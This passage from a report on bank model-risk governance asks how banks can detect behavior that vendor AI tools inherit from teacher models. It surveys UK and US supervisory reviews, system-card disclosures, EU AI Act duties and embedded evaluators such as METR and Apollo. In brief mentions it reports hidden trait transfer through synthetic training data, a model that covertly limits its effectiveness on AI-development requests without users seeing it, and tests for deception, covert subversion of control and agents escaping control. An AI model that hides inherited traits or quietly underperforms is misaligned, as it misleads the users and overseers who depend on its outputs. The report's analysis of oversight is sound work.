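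With these results, the validator can show the vendor that the errors moved from one subject to another between two dates, and ask which model wrote the training summaries before and after. If the vendor names the new small model and its weights are public, she can download the original and use it as the earlier version in a reference-based test. She would still have to guess the vendor's instructions and choose the candidate teachers, so the result would be less certain than in the published experiments.

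If the vendor will not answer, the bank can still treat the release as a material change, repeat the validation and add a test for repeat complaints. The new test would cover only the fault the bank happened to find.

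## What surveys and supervisory reviews show banks doing

A bank could run most of the checks described so far, but few public sources show which ones banks do run. The evidence consists of supervisors' reviews, surveys, private roundtables and news reports, much of it from the UK.

### The PRA's review of AI models

In 2025 the PRA reviewed how firms govern AI and machine learning models under SS1/23, its principles for model risk management. It presented its observations to chief risk officers in sessions with 21 firms on October 20 and 22 (Bank of England, *The PRA holds model risk management roundtable on artificial intelligence*, 2025). The slides do not give the number of firms or models reviewed (Bank of England, *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable*, 2025), so the observations show that certain faults exist at UK firms, but not how common they are. Most of the observations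 concern machine learning in general, and the slides do not cover generative AI or vendor models separately.

Some firms' inventories contradicted their own policies. In the PRA's example, a policy rates every AI model as at least medium complexity, but the inventory lists AI models as low complexity. A summarizing tool listed this way might get a light review without anyone deciding that it should. The PRA also warned that a low-rated model can matter more than its rating suggests if the bank uses the same technique in many countries or portfolios.

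The PRA was more critical of methods for explaining a model's output. Two popular methods, SHAP and LIME, estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction. They assume that the inputs vary independently, which is rarely true of bank data. Suppose people with higher incomes pay higher rents. To isolate the effect of income, such a method may run the model on an applicant who earns £15,000 a year and pays £36,000 in rent. The model's training data included no one like that, so the prediction is unreliable, but the method still uses it to calculate the explanation.

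Two of the regulator's researchers, Ivona Cickovic and Andrea Serafino, compared these methods on data for which they knew the true importance of each variable. In some of the resulting lists, a variable whose true rank was 35th or 36th came second. The PRA concluded that such explanations are likely to mislead. A summarizing tool's inputs are words, which depend heavily on one another, so a vendor's chart of how much the word "part-time" affected a summary would be weak evidence for or against a slant. Matched loan files are a better test because both files in a pair can describe a plausible applicant.

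The PRA also observed that firms often test models on carefully prepared data and then use them on messier material. For instance, a bank might test its summarizing tool on typed complaints even though many customers send photographs of handwritten letters. Testing on held-back development data does not solve this, because that data comes from the same unrepresentative sample.

Firms generally based how often they monitored a model on its tier, but their policies did not set numerical limits on performance. The PRA thinks six months may be too long between checks for a model that recalibrates itself. The same concern applies to a product that a vendor can update without notice. If a bank uses such a product to summarize 2,000 files a week and checks it twice a year, it will process about 26,000 files, on average, between an unannounced change and the next check.

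The PRA suggested clear numerical triggers for revalidation. To catch inherited behavior, a trigger needs to limit the size of a slant, for example by setting the largest acceptable gap between matched files. The first test can then catch a slant that was there from the start, which a limit on deterioration would miss.

The PRA also suggested that firms approve fallback models in advance and, in extreme cases, have "kill switches" to shut a model off. A fallback is less useful if it was trained from the same teacher model, because it may have inherited the same behavior. A kill switch is useful only if the bank can do the work without the model. If staff had to read those 2,000 files themselves, at 15 minutes each, the bank would need 500 hours of staff time a week, or about 13 full-time employees.

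### Should banks still try to understand a model's inner workings?

In late 2025 the Bank of England held three roundtables to learn what was constraining firms' adoption of AI. One was for smaller "challenger" banks and large banks focused on the UK, one was for the biggest global banks, and one was for insurers. Its February 2026 summary names no speakers and usually attributes a view to "several" or "some" participants, so readers can't tell how many banks held it.

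Most participants saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI, and several praised SS1/23 as pragmatic. But several also said traditional validation would not be sustainable as generative and agentic AI spread. Validators have usually tried to understand how a model turns inputs into outputs, an approach participants considered no longer tenable, or at least not fully effective, for increasingly complex models. Several wanted risk managers to focus more on testing, monitoring and guardrails around the whole system's results.

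There are good reasons for this change. A bank cannot see the inner workings of a model it rents. Downloading a model gives it that access, but this may help less than expected, since well-chosen prompts often did better than white-box tools in the auditing experiments. Testing the output also needs little help from the vendor and can reveal a slant whichever model the slant came from. A validator who spends a week comparing summaries with the files they summarize will probably come across any common fault, which is more useful than spending the week writing about how language models work.

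A validator will probably miss a rare fault unless she has a reason to look in a particular place. Knowing how the vendor made the model may give her that reason.

The participants' argument about model weights gives a bank no reason to stop asking about training data. It is very hard to explain how billions of weights produce a sentence, but a vendor can say in one line which model wrote its training examples. The participants also had an interest in lighter validation, because some saw their own risk departments' caution as a possible cause of delay. Even so, few validators could explain the weights, however much time they had.

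Participants also described slow contract negotiations with AI providers, many of which did not know what regulated firms have to demonstrate. Several suggested that the Bank bring financial and technology companies together to agree on minimum standards for providers, while some expected the market to produce them eventually. Such standards could require providers to name any model used to write or grade their training data, which would help small banks most.

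The consultancy Oliver Wyman heard similar complaints on October 9, 2025, at a roundtable for heads of model risk from 10 banks and building societies. The attendees described gaps in inventories, monitoring and validation, and said that many vendors came from outside banking and did not know its controls. They also discussed the incentive to classify a tool as something other than a model to reduce the work. Oliver Wyman advises banks on these matters, so it has a commercial reason to report gaps, but banks would not bring up the classification incentive to make themselves look good.

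In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, deputy governor Breeden (2026) rejected the charge from Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach. Breeden wrote in April that the Bank would repeat the roundtables and, during 2026, build on its model risk principles, partly by using what it had learned about good practice.

### What UK firms know about the systems they buy

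The most recent figures come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the Bank of England's fourth joint survey with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), published on October 26. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and other companies responded, and 105 of them completed the full questionnaire.

| | 2024 survey | 2026 survey |
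|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | 75% | 86% |
| Share of AI systems that come from third parties | 33% | 39% |
| Share of AI systems that firms rate as highly material | 16% | 7% |
| Share of highly material systems that come from third parties | 35% | 53% |

The regulators caution against direct comparison because the respondents and the survey's scope changed. A few companies also heavily influence the figures, since ten firms reported 43 percent of all the systems, according to *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026). But the trend toward buying important systems is probably real. The number of highly material systems rose even though their share of all systems fell, so if the third-party share of them went from 35 to 53 percent, the number that firms reported buying from outside must have grown by more than half.

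Only 24 percent of respondents reported deep knowledge of third-party AI, compared with 77 percent for systems they had developed themselves. Wraight also reports that 81 percent relied on vendors' assurances and contracts. The most common governance difficulty, selected by 54 percent, was applying model risk principles to vendor models, and 34 percent called limited transparency a major constraint on adopting third-party AI.

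The 24 percent figure is self-reported, and a firm can know a product well without knowing where its behavior came from. A bank that had used the summarizing tool for two years might know its settings, its error rate and the files it handles badly, and reasonably report deep knowledge, without having heard of the teacher model. Probably fewer than 24 percent of firms know which models were used to train their vendors' models.

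The 2024 edition is now mainly useful for historical comparison. Tech Monitor reported that 46 percent of firms surveyed said they only partly understood the AI they used and 34 percent said they understood it completely, with understanding weakest at firms that relied on third-party systems. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that foundation models made up 17 percent of AI uses. Two years later, generative AI accounted for 56 percent of systems, an increase too large to be explained only by the difference between the two categories.

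The survey also shows that written AI policies are far more common than routine checks. According to DIGIT, 94 percent of the firms that completed the full questionnaire had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring, and about half reported periodic reviews. Having no ongoing monitoring is a more basic problem than having a six-month interval that may be too long.

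The FCA has also been collecting evidence through supervision. Its *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October, gives examples of good and poor practice from its supervisory work, industry contacts and testing programs. Lawyers expect the FCA to act on failings it detected at more than 200 financial companies, according to Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*. That figure covers the whole industry, so it is weak evidence of how banks validate vendor models.

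### What US examiners asked in 2026

American examiners discuss these matters with banks in private, so the public evidence comes mainly from anonymous sources. Three described routine examinations by the OCC and the Federal Reserve in Reuters' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (June 2026). Examiners asked banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending, customer identity checks and sanctions screening. They also asked about vendors, subcontractors, client data, human oversight, kill switches and plans for failures. One source said AI came up in every examination.

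At that point the examiners were gathering information about banks' practices rather than issuing instructions. A map of AI in lending should include the summarizing tool if loan officers rely on it, and a bank that had to draw one might discover tools missing from its inventory. The question about subcontractors goes further down the supply chain, but a truthful answer could still omit the teacher model.

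By October, regulators were asking more pointed questions. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, reported for Reuters that three top US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were questioning banks about advanced AI. Sources said the questions included whether banks used Chinese-developed technology, used AI agents in cyber defense, and could control increasingly autonomous systems. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. The main worries were cyberattacks and agents that escape control, which are more urgent for supervisors than slanted summaries.

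The question about Chinese technology comes closest to covering lineage, but a model's country of origin is a poor substitute for its history. Suppose one vendor fine-tunes a Chinese model on summaries written by an American model, and another fine-tunes an American model on summaries written by a Chinese one. A bank would probably answer yes for the first product and no for the second, although the second may have learned more of its summarizing behavior from a Chinese model. Many banks could not answer reliably for either product without asking the vendor.

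Anonymous accounts can be selective, and neither article gives the number of banks that received each question. But the articles are consistent with each other, and the OCC's November framework for examiners covers many of the same topics, including vendors, human involvement and resilience.

### Open-weight models inside other products

On November 20, 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Over seven months, the committees collected documents and briefings from three companies, none of them banks: Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which developed the Cursor coding tool. They also held closed roundtables with agencies, companies and researchers.

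The committees' Republican chairs warn that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products without disclosing its origin. They found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used but that much of this use was hard to track. One reason is that the models are often free. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid nothing to the Chinese developers and had no commercial agreements with them, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). A bank that searched its invoices for model developers' names would likewise miss a downloaded model inside a vendor's product.

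Airbnb has a summarizing tool quite similar to the bank's. The tool, a customized version of Alibaba's Qwen, handles about 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day. At that volume, a fault that affected one summary in 10,000 would appear 25 times a day. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 each to run. It estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, which suggests that a bank with a kill switch could still wait a long time for a permanent replacement.

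These details are good evidence that companies build open-weight models into services that customers know under another name. They are weaker evidence that a buyer could not find out which model a service uses, since all three companies told the committees which models they used. The chairs want Congress to support American competitors to these models, so they had a reason to choose striking cases. That does not cast doubt on the figures that the companies supplied.

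The chairs also found that the models' behavior and security can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect. This fits the experiments on hidden behavior, but it applies equally to American models. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairs' 12 recommendations include a standard for where models come from and an AI "bill of materials", which lists a product's components. For the summarizing tool, the bill would presumably name the small model, but it would name the teacher only if it also covered the sources of training data.

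In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* for October 2025, members warned that widespread use of the same or similar models, even from different vendors, could spread flaws quickly across institutions. They did not measure how many banks depend on each model.

### Whether any bank has looked for inherited behavior

Public accounts of these surveys, reviews and examinations include no case of a bank testing a vendor's model for inherited dispositions or finding any. This is weak evidence that no bank has done so. The figures regulators have published cover how well firms understand their systems, not whether they know which models generated the training data. A bank that found such a behavior would probably raise it privately with the vendor, and an examiner who learned of it could not normally publish the details.

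A bank could also have found an inherited disposition without recognizing it. Suppose a reviewer reports that the summarizing tool is too negative about irregular income, the vendor adds an instruction to use neutral language, and the summaries improve. The bank would record an ordinary vendor error that had been fixed. Nobody would have reason to ask whether the behavior came from the teacher model, the small model or the vendor's original instructions. The new instruction might also have fixed it in summaries of loan files but not of complaints.

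The Bank of England and the FCA could ask firms in their next survey how many of their third-party language models they have this information for: which other models wrote or graded the training data. They could also ask whether firms had used that information to choose their tests. If most firms answered "none" to the first question, supervisors would at least know that the lack of reported cases means very little.

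## What developers disclose and which authorities can demand more

If a bank cannot find a disposition by testing, it has to rely on what the developer discloses. With each release, developers of leading models usually publish a system card or model card that describes the model, the developer's tests and their results. A card is the closest equivalent to the evidence that banks used to request from scorecard vendors, but it is weaker because the developer chose the tests and rarely shares the data behind them. Outside assessors now see more than developers publish, and some public authorities can demand more, but few of them have a reason to look for the behavior that worries a bank.

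### System cards as validation evidence

A validator would want a model card to name any teacher models, describe the synthetic data, report tests for hidden traits, and list changes since the last version.

In June 2026, Anthropic published one card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same weights but have different safeguards. Newer versions have since replaced both. Anthropic lists the models' training data as public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and "synthetic data generated by other models", but doesn't name those other models. They could be another company's models or earlier Claude models. Earlier Claude models may share a base with the new ones, which would meet the main condition for hidden transfer. *Behold Mythos!*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists training data and methods among the things Anthropic did not disclose.

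The 2025 card for Claude 4 was even vaguer, referring to "data we generated internally at Anthropic", which could mean text written by staff or generated by models. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, part of an index of developers' openness, still gave Anthropic a point for disclosing how it acquired its data. A bank that relies on such an index should check what earned each point, because a developer can score well without naming a teacher model.

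Anthropic reports far more about its tests. According to Anthropic, a card from April 2026 includes a review of training data, monitoring during training, an automated audit of behavior and tests by an outside firm, Andon Labs. Anthropic reported a low level of misaligned behavior, such as deception, in the June model, similar to that of an earlier model, Opus 4.8. This is useful to a bank that worries about deception, but it doesn't show whether the model describes irregular income too harshly. Like a comparison with a teacher, a comparison with a predecessor also can't reveal a trait that both models share.

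For a bank, the most useful part of the model card may be its account of what changed from the previous model. Anthropic disclosed that the June model had become worse in some ways at responding to users who discussed suicide and self-harm. It dealt with this largely by changing the system prompt of claude.ai, its own chat service. A bank that uses the model through an API does not get that prompt. Some customers in debt mention suicide in their complaints, so a bank using the model to handle complaints would need its own fix, and it might not know that without reading the card.

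The same card disclosed a triggered behavior. According to the passage quoted in Hacker News' *System Card* discussion, Anthropic limited the model's effectiveness on requests about developing leading language models, and users would not see when this happened. A bank's tests would almost certainly have missed this limit, because loan files don't contain questions about building training pipelines. The limit is unlikely to affect a bank's summaries, but it shows that developers can disclose behavior customers would have little chance of discovering.

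Disclosure varies more among open-weight models. Google's entry on Gemma 4's "model dependencies" covers parent weights but not teachers. Nvidia's 2025 card for Nemotron Nano 9B v2, a small reasoning model, discloses much more. It lists synthetic datasets and the models that generated them, including DeepSeek-R1 and several of Alibaba's Qwen models. Nemotron is therefore an American model with Chinese teachers. Nvidia earns most of its money from chips, which probably makes it easier to publish its methods.

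| Item | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (weights not public) | Nemotron Nano 9B v2 (open weights) |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher models | Anthropic mentions "other models" without naming them | Nvidia names the models behind its synthetic datasets |
| Synthetic data | Anthropic confirms that it used some | Nvidia lists the datasets |
| Tests for hidden traits | Anthropic's own tests for deception, misuse and similar behavior | A bank can run its own tests on the weights |
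| Changes since the last version | Some, including regressions | A bank can run old and new versions side by side |

A bank can use a developer's model card to decide what to test. In the validation file, the bank should treat the card as the developer's own evidence about a particular release, so a card for a June release doesn't support a different release that the vendor installed in October.

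### What EU law gives companies downstream

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose AI models (roughly the same as foundation models) to prepare technical documentation for authorities, a shorter set for companies that build the model into their own systems, and a public summary of the training content. Providers of models that were on the market before that date have until August 2027 to comply.

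Downstream companies are entitled to information on the model's capabilities and limits, and on the type and provenance of its training data. The Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that helps providers comply, includes a form for documenting this. Two of its entries matter for lineage. Downstream companies receive the entry on any model that the provider modified or fine-tuned to make the new one. Only authorities can receive the entry on how the provider obtained its data, including the models and methods it used to generate synthetic data.

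The public summary partly makes up for this. The European Commission's template has a section on synthetic data, where providers name any models on the market that they used to generate the data. A validator who finds no teacher model named in the system card can look there next. Providers of open-weight models must also publish the summary, though they need not prepare the other two sets unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

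None of this documentation would identify the teacher of the summarizing tool. The small model's developer would publish a summary of its own training, which could help the bank investigate direct descent but would not cover the teacher's summaries, because the vendor added them afterwards. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning on several thousand summaries uses a tiny fraction of that. The bank also would not receive the form directly, because the vendor built the model into a system and the bank bought the finished software.

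The Act's rules for high-risk systems would help more. They cover systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals, except those used to detect fraud. Providers will have to examine the origin of their training data. For a distilled tool, that should lead them to the teacher model. These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU legislators agreed in May to postpone them until December 2, 2027.

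It is uncertain whether the summarizing tool would count as high-risk. The Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work for a human assessment, and a vendor could argue that summarizing is preparatory. The exemption does not apply if the system materially influences the decision or profiles individuals. If loan officers read the summaries instead of the file, it would be hard to argue that the tool is merely preparatory. Summarizing complaints is not on the high-risk list, so the same tool could be subject to these rules in the lending department but not the complaints department.

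### Assessors inside the developers

In October 2026, Anthropic brought six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, into its offices. The six have access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can require redactions within set categories of sensitive information and decides what belongs in each category.

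These terms are better than the earlier ones for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). That review was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed its publication, although it made no redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives training information as an example of what the company considers too commercially sensitive to publish but can show to evaluators. METR might therefore learn which models generated Claude's training data but be unable to disclose this.

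OpenAI followed in November with four assessors:

| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, a safety lab | Whether models could covertly work against their developer's intentions | Six staff for four months; access includes relevant training data and selected checkpoints (saved stages of training) |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
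| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, unpaid; no publication about models OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models | Problems during training runs | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish what it learns |

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out common protocols on access, conflicts of interest and publication. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the program appears much more restrictive. Transluce also says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and any request for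 more access, but Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an assessment that comes closer to the question of inheritance, since it covers whether training gave models an incentive to subvert control. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can request redaction of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that an older model wrote a fifth of the training examples. If OpenAI declined to confirm this and Apollo found no record of it, Apollo could report the refusal but not what the engineer said.

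Critics doubt that such assessors are independent. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026) disputes this comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has close social ties to AI companies, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. The last point is the strongest, because a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, helps businesses deploy AI, so it has a commercial interest in those businesses trusting the technology. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

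METR's record partly answers this criticism, because it shows that an assessor without legal authority can still embarrass a company. In May, METR (2026) publicly found that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

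How much a bank could rely on these reports depends on what it wants to know. An assessor who has read training records has much better evidence of whether a model sabotages its users' work than the bank could collect. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model miss problems from earlier in development, and a bank can test only the finished model. But none of the announced assessments covers lending, complaints or the treatment of products. A report could also be about the wrong model. For example, an assessment of an OpenAI model would not cover the summarizing tool, though it would provide some useful information about the teacher if the vendor had rented that model.

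Before citing a report, a validator should check which version the assessor examined, what access the developer refused, and whether redactions affected the conclusions. For example, in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that it had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted otherwise.

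The report is still an expert opinion, not an audit against a standard. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies do not yet make structured safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify, and that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on the tests. An assessor who finds another model's text in the training data has no standard for deciding how much is too much, comparable to the accounting rules a financial auditor uses to check a bank's accounts.

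Readers without the legal power to demand redacted information, such as a bank with forty branches, are unlikely to obtain it. In November, the chair of a House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the redactions in METR's report on the company's AI research. On December 4, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, declined to provide the omitted information because it was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. She accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify.

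### Who can compel a developer

#### United States

The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets federal banking agencies examine certain services that a company performs for a bank, including clerical, bookkeeping, accounting and statistical work, as if the bank were doing the work on its own premises. Summarizing loan files plausibly counts as clerical work, so the Act may cover the vendor of the summarizing tool. It might also cover a developer whose model a bank calls directly. It probably does not cover the teacher model's developer, which performs no service for the bank.

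It is also unclear whether the power extends to training data. An agency could argue that it cannot judge the service without knowing how the developer trained the model. The developer could reply that training happened before it had any contract with the bank and is not part of the service. Examination reports are confidential, and no public record shows that an agency has used the Act to examine a foundation model developer. Claims Journal's *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock* (2026) reports that the OCC was running its own trial of Anthropic's Mythos in May 2026. The trial gave the OCC experience with the product but was not an examination of Anthropic.

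The Consumer Bankers Association's *Third Party Risk Management* (2026), written with three other groups, describes more practical limits. The agencies have too few examiners, and examining a large technology company under rules designed for banks is complicated. It is also unsettled whether an agency can send a formal supervisory warning directly to a company that is not a bank. The groups suspect that most of these obstacles are matters of priority rather than law.

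Credit unions are in a weaker position than banks. In a May 2025 report on AI in financial services, the Government Accountability Office found that their federal supervisor lacks the power to examine technology companies that serve them. It again recommended that Congress grant this power, and it found the supervisor's model risk guidance too limited in scope and detail.

#### United Kingdom

Since January 2025, the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA have had rules for "critical third parties", companies whose failure could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury decides which companies qualify, and in January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee criticized it for not having designated any.

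Designation would give the regulators broad powers to demand information, commission expert reviews and investigate. A critical third party must also manage changes to its services and risks in its own supply chain. A regulator could use these requirements to ask about an abrupt change of model, and perhaps about training data. But the regime is about keeping services running, and a model that never fails would meet that aim even if it always made angry complaints sound mild.

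Regulators may be starting to pay more attention to model developers. TLT's *The Bank of England and PRA set out plans for safe AI* reports that the Bank of England's AI Consortium is studying the concentration of risk in outside model providers. The Bank is also working with the UK's AI Security Institute, which has tested leading models by agreement with their developers.

#### European Union

Under a similar regime, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), European financial supervisors designated 19 critical technology providers in November 2025, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was on that first list. Supervisors can inspect designated companies, demand documents from them and fine those that do not cooperate. Designation by company has limits, though, because a supervisor overseeing Google's cloud business has much more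 reason to ask about outages and security than about who wrote the training data for a model hosted there.

The EU AI Act gives authorities the most direct access to information about training. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's obligations on providers of general-purpose models. It can demand their technical documentation, which covers the models used to generate synthetic data, and request further information. It can also evaluate a model directly, restrict its sale, and fine the provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. As of December 4, 2026, the Commission had not announced a formal investigation of a developer under these powers.

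| Power | Whom it reaches | Model developers so far | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Service Company Act (US) | Companies that perform certain services for banks | No publicly known examination | Unclear |
| Critical third parties regime (UK) | Companies the Treasury designates | No company of any kind by January 2026 | Possible, if relevant to resilience |
| DORA (EU) | Technology providers that supervisors designate | Google and Microsoft businesses, designated for technology services; not OpenAI or Anthropic in the 2025 list | Possible, if relevant to technology risk |
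| AI Act (EU) | Providers of general-purpose models | No formal investigation announced by December 4, 2026 | Yes, through documentation and further requests |

### One authority sees the use and another the training

If examiners noticed the same harsh treatment of irregular income in loan summaries at a dozen European banks, they could ask each bank how it uses and tested the tool and what the vendor told it. They would usually have no direct way to question the developer of the teacher model. Officials at the Commission's AI Office could demand that developer's records, but they would not have seen the loan summaries. They are also most likely to look for systemic risks such as help with cyberattacks, which are very different from a slight bias against people with irregular income.

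In the EU, bank supervisors normally enforce the AI Act for high-risk systems that banks use in their financial services. A supervisor can obtain such a system's training data from the provider. If it also needs information about the underlying general-purpose model and cannot get it, it can ask the AI Office to enforce access. The AI Office then has 30 days to pass on what it considers relevant.

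This would let a bank supervisor trace bias in a credit tool back through its training. It will matter little before the credit scoring duties apply in December 2027, and it covers only high-risk systems. It is also most useful for models inside the product, which the teacher model is not. A supervisor who found the teacher's name in the vendor's training data might therefore have to persuade the AI Office that the teacher's records were relevant to the tool.

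The US and the UK have no equivalent procedure. Bank of England staff can talk to the AI Security Institute, but the institute depends on developers' cooperation and may have promised to keep what it learns confidential.

### Proposed remedies and their costs

The bank trade groups want regulators to accept reports from banks about vendors that refuse to provide information. Agencies could look for patterns in the reports and examine the least cooperative vendors first. The groups think this possibility alone might make vendors more helpful, much as banks already use the 2023 guidance on third parties as leverage. The proposal would cost little, but it would work badly when a vendor doesn't know the answer. The groups concede that even a vendor acting in good faith may be unable to supply everything that banks are supposed to request.

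Agencies could go further and examine the main model developers themselves. The groups don't recommend this now, but they want agencies to study it and to address model risk in their existing examinations of service providers. Examining developers directly could take far less staff time than having each bank question them, which weakens the usual objection about cost. More than 4,000 US banking organizations have to manage third-party risk. If each spent ten hours asking one developer the same questions, they would spend more than 40,000 hours in total, while five examiners working for three months would spend about 2,600. Finding five examiners who understand both distillation and lending is a harder problem than cost.

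Congress could also settle which companies the 1962 law covers. State attorneys general have been urging Congress to act on AI in finance. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) contrasts their position with that of the banking agencies, which spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance.

To reduce duplication, the trade groups suggest a standard set of due diligence questions that regulators would recognize. It could include the EU form's questions about parent models and synthetic data, so that developers who had already answered them in Europe would have little extra work. A standard form can become a formality, with vendors answering only the listed questions and examiners checking only that each has an answer. Participants in the groups' roundtable already considered DORA and Singapore's third-party rules too prescriptive. But even a form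 completed as a formality would be an improvement for lineage, which many banks don't currently ask about.

Developers' strongest objection to disclosure is that it would reveal trade secrets. A full list of teacher models, with the amount of text from each and how the developer filtered it, would help competitors copy the developer's model. The teachers' names alone reveal much less, and Nvidia publishes such names without apparent harm. But developers accused of distilling without permission would still have a reason to omit them.

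Developers could avoid some of this by disclosing to a supervisor in confidence, but the supervisor might then be unable to tell the banks. The trade groups note that confidentiality rules already make it hard for banks and vendors to exchange information about risk. The supervisor could get around this by giving banks a test without naming the teacher model or its developer. For example, if it learned that a widely used teacher plays down angry complaints, it could tell every bank that uses a summarizing tool to test the tool on 100 matched complaints, calm and angry.

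Embedded assessors could supply the same kind of lead without a new law. Anthropic aims to have a proposal by December 15, 2026, on how governments could support them, including their funding, access and independence. An assessor already reading training records would need little extra time to note which models generated the data. Bank supervisors could suggest traits to look for, though they would need to know enough about distillation to ask useful questions. Someone would also have to pay for the additional tests, and an assessor invited by the developer could still lose access.
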